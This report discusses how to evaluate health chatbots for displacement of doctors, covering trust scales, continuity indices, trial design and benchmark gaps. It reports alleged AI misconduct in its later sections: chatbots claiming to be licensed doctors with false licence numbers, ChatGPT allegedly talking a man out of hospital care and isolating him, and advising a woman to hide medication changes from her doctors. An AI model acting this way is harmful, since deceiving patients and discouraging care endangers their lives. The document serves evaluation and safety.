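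Pharmacy records can show when a user has stopped a treatment without telling their GP. If the woman on ramipril doesn't collect her next supply and her GP's notes still list the drug, she has probably done this. The method misses people who collect their tablets but don't take them, so the survey should also include a question about stopping treatment.

The evaluator should count two kinds of disclosure separately: whether the patient told the GP that she had stopped her tablets, and whether she mentioned the assistant.

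Trust is the hardest measure to interpret because the right amount depends on the doctor. Suppose 95 of 100 users received sound advice from their doctors and five received bad advice. One version of the assistant leaves trust unchanged after sound advice and lowers it by 20 points after bad advice, so average trust falls by one point. Another version praises every doctor and raises everyone's trust by two points. The second version has the better average, although it made five people more confident in bad advice. Evaluators should therefore have clinicians judge the doctor's advice without knowing which version the patient used, and report the change in trust separately for sound and unsound advice.

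### Scales for trust and shared decisions

Researchers have already validated several suitable questionnaires, checking that the answers are consistent and reflect what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale has ten statements about the patient's own doctor, and the older Trust in Physician Scale has eleven. For shared decision making, the SDM-Q-9 asks patients nine questions about how they and the doctor reached a decision. CollaboRATE asks three, about how much effort the doctor made to explain the problem, listen to what matters to the patient, and take that into account in choosing what to do next. With Observer OPTION-5, trained raters score a recording of the consultation on five items.

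A short scale such as CollaboRATE suits an app because even tired or ill people may finish it. But patients tend to rate their doctors highly, which leaves little room for scores to improve. Recordings avoid that problem, though they cost far more and need the doctor's consent. I'd use CollaboRATE for everyone and recordings for a small random sample.

The questions must be about the doctor. If a developer replaces "my doctor" with "the assistant", the result is a new, unvalidated questionnaire, and a high score may mean that the user now prefers the assistant.

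### How the continuity index misleads

An evaluator may also want to know whether users keep seeing the same clinician. A common measure is the usual provider continuity index:

index = visits to the most-seen doctor / all visits

The index runs from 0 to 1. Where patients have a named doctor, researchers may count visits to that doctor instead. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, a Norwegian study of patients with COPD, diabetes and other chronic conditions, did this and describes the index as a proxy for personal continuity, "not a direct measure".

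A patient might see her usual doctor at five of her eight visits one year, then start using an assistant and see that doctor at three of four visits the next year. Her index would rise from 0.63 to 0.75, although she saw the doctor two fewer times. If she made only one visit all year, her index would be 1, the maximum.

More elaborate measures don't solve this. The review *Association between continuity of care (COC), healthcare use and costs* found 14 measures in studies based on insurance claims. The most widely used was the Bice–Boxerman index, which measures how far visits are spread across different doctors:

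index = (sum of squared visits to each doctor − N) / (N × (N − 1))

where N is the total number of visits. The table assumes that the patient saw a different doctor at each of her other visits.

| Visits in the year | With usual doctor | Usual provider index | Bice–Boxerman index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Cannot be calculated |

The last row matters most for displacement, because a patient who has nearly stopped seeing doctors gets either a perfect score or no score at all. In *Relationship between Longitudinal Continuity of Primary Care and Likelihood of Death*, an analysis of national insurance data, only 59–63% of the population had a score in any six-month period. Among patients with two to seven visits, the median score was 1.00, the maximum, so an assistant couldn't have raised the scores of at least half of them.

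Which visits a continuity index counts also matters. The Norwegian study included out-of-hours care, while *Impact of family practice continuity of care on unplanned hospital use* counted only visits within the patient's own practice. If an assistant sent users to walk-in clinics instead of their GPs, an index that counts only practice visits could miss the change.

The same study also used a sequential index, the share of consecutive pairs of visits that were with the same doctor. This helps when an assistant has supported a sensible change of doctor, as with the woman whose GP never examined her tight chest. If she sees one doctor four times and then another four times, her usual provider index is 0.5, but six of the seven consecutive pairs match, so her sequential index is 0.86. If she alternated between the two doctors, her sequential index would be 0.

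*Relationship between continuity of care and adverse outcomes*, a study of older adults with diabetes, also measures the share of a patient's doctors from one period whom the patient sees again in the next. This share falls when a patient drops out of care, but also when a broken wrist heals and the patient no longer needs the surgeon. Evaluators should report whichever index they choose alongside the number of visits to the usual doctor, the total number of visits and the reasons for them.

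### When fewer visits are a gain

The same fall in visits can be good or bad, depending on the reason. Two men might each go from eight visits to four. One used to book an appointment whenever he had a cold or wanted a normal blood test explained, and the assistant now helps him with these, which saves him four trips. The other has diabetes and has stopped going to his reviews because the assistant told him his readings looked fine, so nobody has checked his feet or eyes.

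An evaluator can estimate how many visits didn't happen by comparing two groups of users. The evaluator should count visits for minor illness and long-term conditions separately, because a combined total can hide a worrying fall. Suppose one group makes 400 visits per 1,000 users for minor illness and 300 for long-term conditions, while the other makes 340 and 270. The 60 fewer visits for minor illness are probably a gain if complications don't rise. The 30 fewer visits for long-term conditions are a warning, and the evaluator should check whether users in the second group missed tests or later needed unplanned hospital care.

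More visits can also do harm. An assistant that refers every patient with a sore throat to a GP will raise the number of completed referrals while making it harder for other patients to get an appointment.

### A trial of two versions

A developer can learn most from a randomised trial. For example, version A might end a referral with "You should see your doctor about this", while version B gives a reason, a deadline and a sentence to say on the phone. The trial would test whether people who get version B are more likely to see the right kind of clinician in time than those who get version A.

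Both versions should use the same rules to decide whom to refer. Otherwise, version B might refer only people with alarming symptoms, who would be more likely to go anyway, making the comparison unfair. The software should randomise each user when those rules call for a referral. It should randomise people rather than conversations, because someone who sees version B in one conversation may remember the sentence in a later one. Emergency warnings should be equally clear in both versions.

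The main outcome would be whether the user had contact with the recommended kind of clinician by the deadline. The evaluator should get this from appointment records or, if those are unavailable, from a call by someone who doesn't know which version the user had. A message asking whether users had been seen could itself prompt them to see a doctor, so any reminder has to be either part of version B or the same for both groups. The analysis would count everyone in the group they started in, including those who deleted the app.

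Suppose 40% of users complete the referral with version A and the developer wants to detect a rise to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the approximate number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the trial needs about 390 people per arm. If a fifth can't be followed up, it should recruit about 490 per arm. Detecting a rise of five percentage points instead of ten would take roughly four times as many.

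Before the trial, the developer should decide how much extra harm would rule out version B. The threshold could be any sign that more users stop a treatment without telling anyone. To show whether either version is better than no assistant, the trial would need a third group who use whatever they normally would, like the control group in the Oxford trial of chatbots.

### Rare harms

A trial of this size provides almost no information about rare, serious harms. Suppose version A leads to a dangerous delay for one user in 1,000. A group of 390 would have 0.4 such cases on average, and about a two-in-three chance of having none. Even if version B doubled the rate, its group might well have none either. To detect that doubling with 80% power, the trial would need about 23,500 people per arm. Detecting an increase from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 with the same power would take about 235,000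 per arm.

Such harms still matter at the scale of these products. If 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health in a week and one in a million is seriously harmed as a result, that is 300 people.

Conversation logs cover enough users to contain some of these cases. A developer can search for users who write that they have stopped a medicine, or who return from hospital after the assistant advised them to wait. Clinicians can read a sample and judge whether the advice contributed. But logs record outcomes only for users who come back and mention them. When a user stops writing, the developer can't tell from the logs whether they got better, died, or lost faith in the assistant and deleted it.

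Incident reports from patients, families and clinicians can fill part of that gap. A GP who finds that a patient cut back on her epilepsy tablets on a chatbot's advice should have an easy way to tell the developer. Developers can't calculate a rate from these reports, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported, but they can use one good report to search millions of conversations for similar cases. Hospitals could also ask, say, 200 patients with a late diagnosis of a lung clot and 200 diagnosed promptly whether they had consulted an AI and what it advised. That would need far fewer people than a trial, although patients who blame a chatbot may remember its advice differently from those who don't.

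### What benchmarks test

Before a trial, developers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) describes it as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 physicians. HealthBench's themes include emergency referrals and seeking missing context, so a model can earn points for sending someone to hospital or asking a necessary question. But it scores only one reply to a prewritten conversation, so it can credit a model for advising someone to see their doctor that day but can't measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

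In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from HealthBench and five other public benchmarks. Physicians reviewed a sample of the labels and judged 97% reasonable. Of the questions, 91.9% were single messages. That leaves about 1,500 longer conversations across all six benchmarks, so most of HealthBench's consumer cases must also be single messages.

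The benchmarks also contain little of what a continuing clinical relationship is usually about. Managing a long-term condition accounted for 5.5% of the questions, whereas such conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Only 5.2% of the questions included lab results, and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record. High blood pressure came up in 139 questions, so a high overall score is very little evidence of how a model would handle the ramipril cough. Rajkomar and colleagues note that they haven't shown models do worse on the neglected topics, only that the benchmarks provide no evidence either way.

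OpenAI's successor, HealthBench Professional, doesn't fill these gaps. It came out in April 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on it, even when they had unlimited time and web access. But the benchmark tests how well a model helps doctors, not whether a patient at home will call one.

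CARE-Bench comes closer because it scores the advice after each new piece of information. With a short instruction, the 11 models chose the right action at the final stage of a case 73.9% of the time on average, but they got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. A test that scored only the final stage would miss many earlier mistakes, and a real user might act on one of them. Hua and colleagues point out that false reassurance may stop a patient from revealing more. Their benchmark can't measure this, because its patients reveal the next fact whatever the model says. They also warn that a score does not establish clinical safety.

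*Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) compared real online consultations with simulated ones and found that real patients more often volunteer information and change the subject. A real user might mention chest pain while asking about a rash. A simulated patient who only answers questions won't do this, so it can't be used to test whether the assistant notices.

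*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' exchanges with doctors on an online forum, acknowledges that it doesn't cover the same patient returning days later with a new symptom. A single conversation can't show whether an assistant later asks if the user went to the appointment or gradually stops recommending one. A developer could test this with a simulated patient who returns six times over two months, gets slowly worse and never follows up on the referral. The assistant should become more insistent and ask what is keeping the patient from going. Because simulated patients predict real behaviour poorly, a good result would justify a trial but not a release.

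### The pull towards engagement

A good referral often ends the conversation, which may be bad for business. Suppose one version of an assistant keeps the woman with the sore calf chatting about stretches for 20 messages, while another sends her to be checked for a clot after five. If a company's ordinary product tests compare versions by messages sent or by how many users return the next day, the company will choose the first version, even if nobody intends any harm.

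Commercial interests can also encourage too many referrals. Amazon offers a health assistant and owns the primary-care chain One Medical, so it could earn money by sending users to its own clinics. A user who already has a GP would then see a clinician but might lose continuity of care. Whether or not Amazon does this, evaluators should record where an assistant sends people who already have a doctor.

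A company can reduce the incentive to maximize use by leaving time spent and return visits out of its targets for health conversations, and by letting the people who measure delayed care stop a release. It could also publish its measures of use and skipped care together, so that outsiders can check whether both rose.

### Legal limits and lawsuits

An assistant that sounds like a doctor may displace one more easily, and some governments have begun to restrict how assistants present themselves. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits terms, letters or phrases implying that a licensed human professional is providing an AI's advice, care or assessments. It doesn't ban an AI from discussing a drug such as ramipril. The law covers both advertising and what the system does in use, so a developer could be liable for what the chatbot writes as well as for a product name.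 Each use of a prohibited term, letters or phrase is a separate violation. Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025) reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI under an older law in May 2026, alleging unauthorised practice of medicine. According to Michigan Public (2026), the state alleges that a character called "Emilie" claimed to be a psychiatrist, offered an investigator an assessment for depression and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter then chose or created doctor characters on other companion sites, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five of the sites gave false licence numbers when prompted. Evaluators can run the same test on a health assistant, preferably late in a long conversation.

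Rules on mental health are stricter. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A developer therefore has to know where a user lives before offering anything that resembles therapy.

Courts may also have to decide when advice becomes medical practice. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from lawyers on his side, lists eight legal claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. Winters alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, coached him against going to hospital while he was developing clots in both lungs, used his faith to deepen his reliance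 on it, and drew him away from friends, family and doctors. He also alleges that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety.

These are unproven allegations. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. The model is also old, and newer models may behave differently.

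The complaint is still useful to evaluators because it describes a failure that unfolds over months. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the chatbot at first told Winters to see a physician, but later allegedly dropped this advice and played down his symptoms. According to Quartz (2026), the complaint alleges that it told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. If these accounts are accurate, a benchmark that sampled only the first conversation would have given the assistant a perfect score for its referral.

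In another suit, the parents of a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication without supervision and to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. They also allege that the chatbot effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering the drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

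Fear of such suits could push developers to put "consult your doctor" on every answer. That would be a weak response to the Winters complaint, since by his own account the chatbot told him at the start to see a physician.
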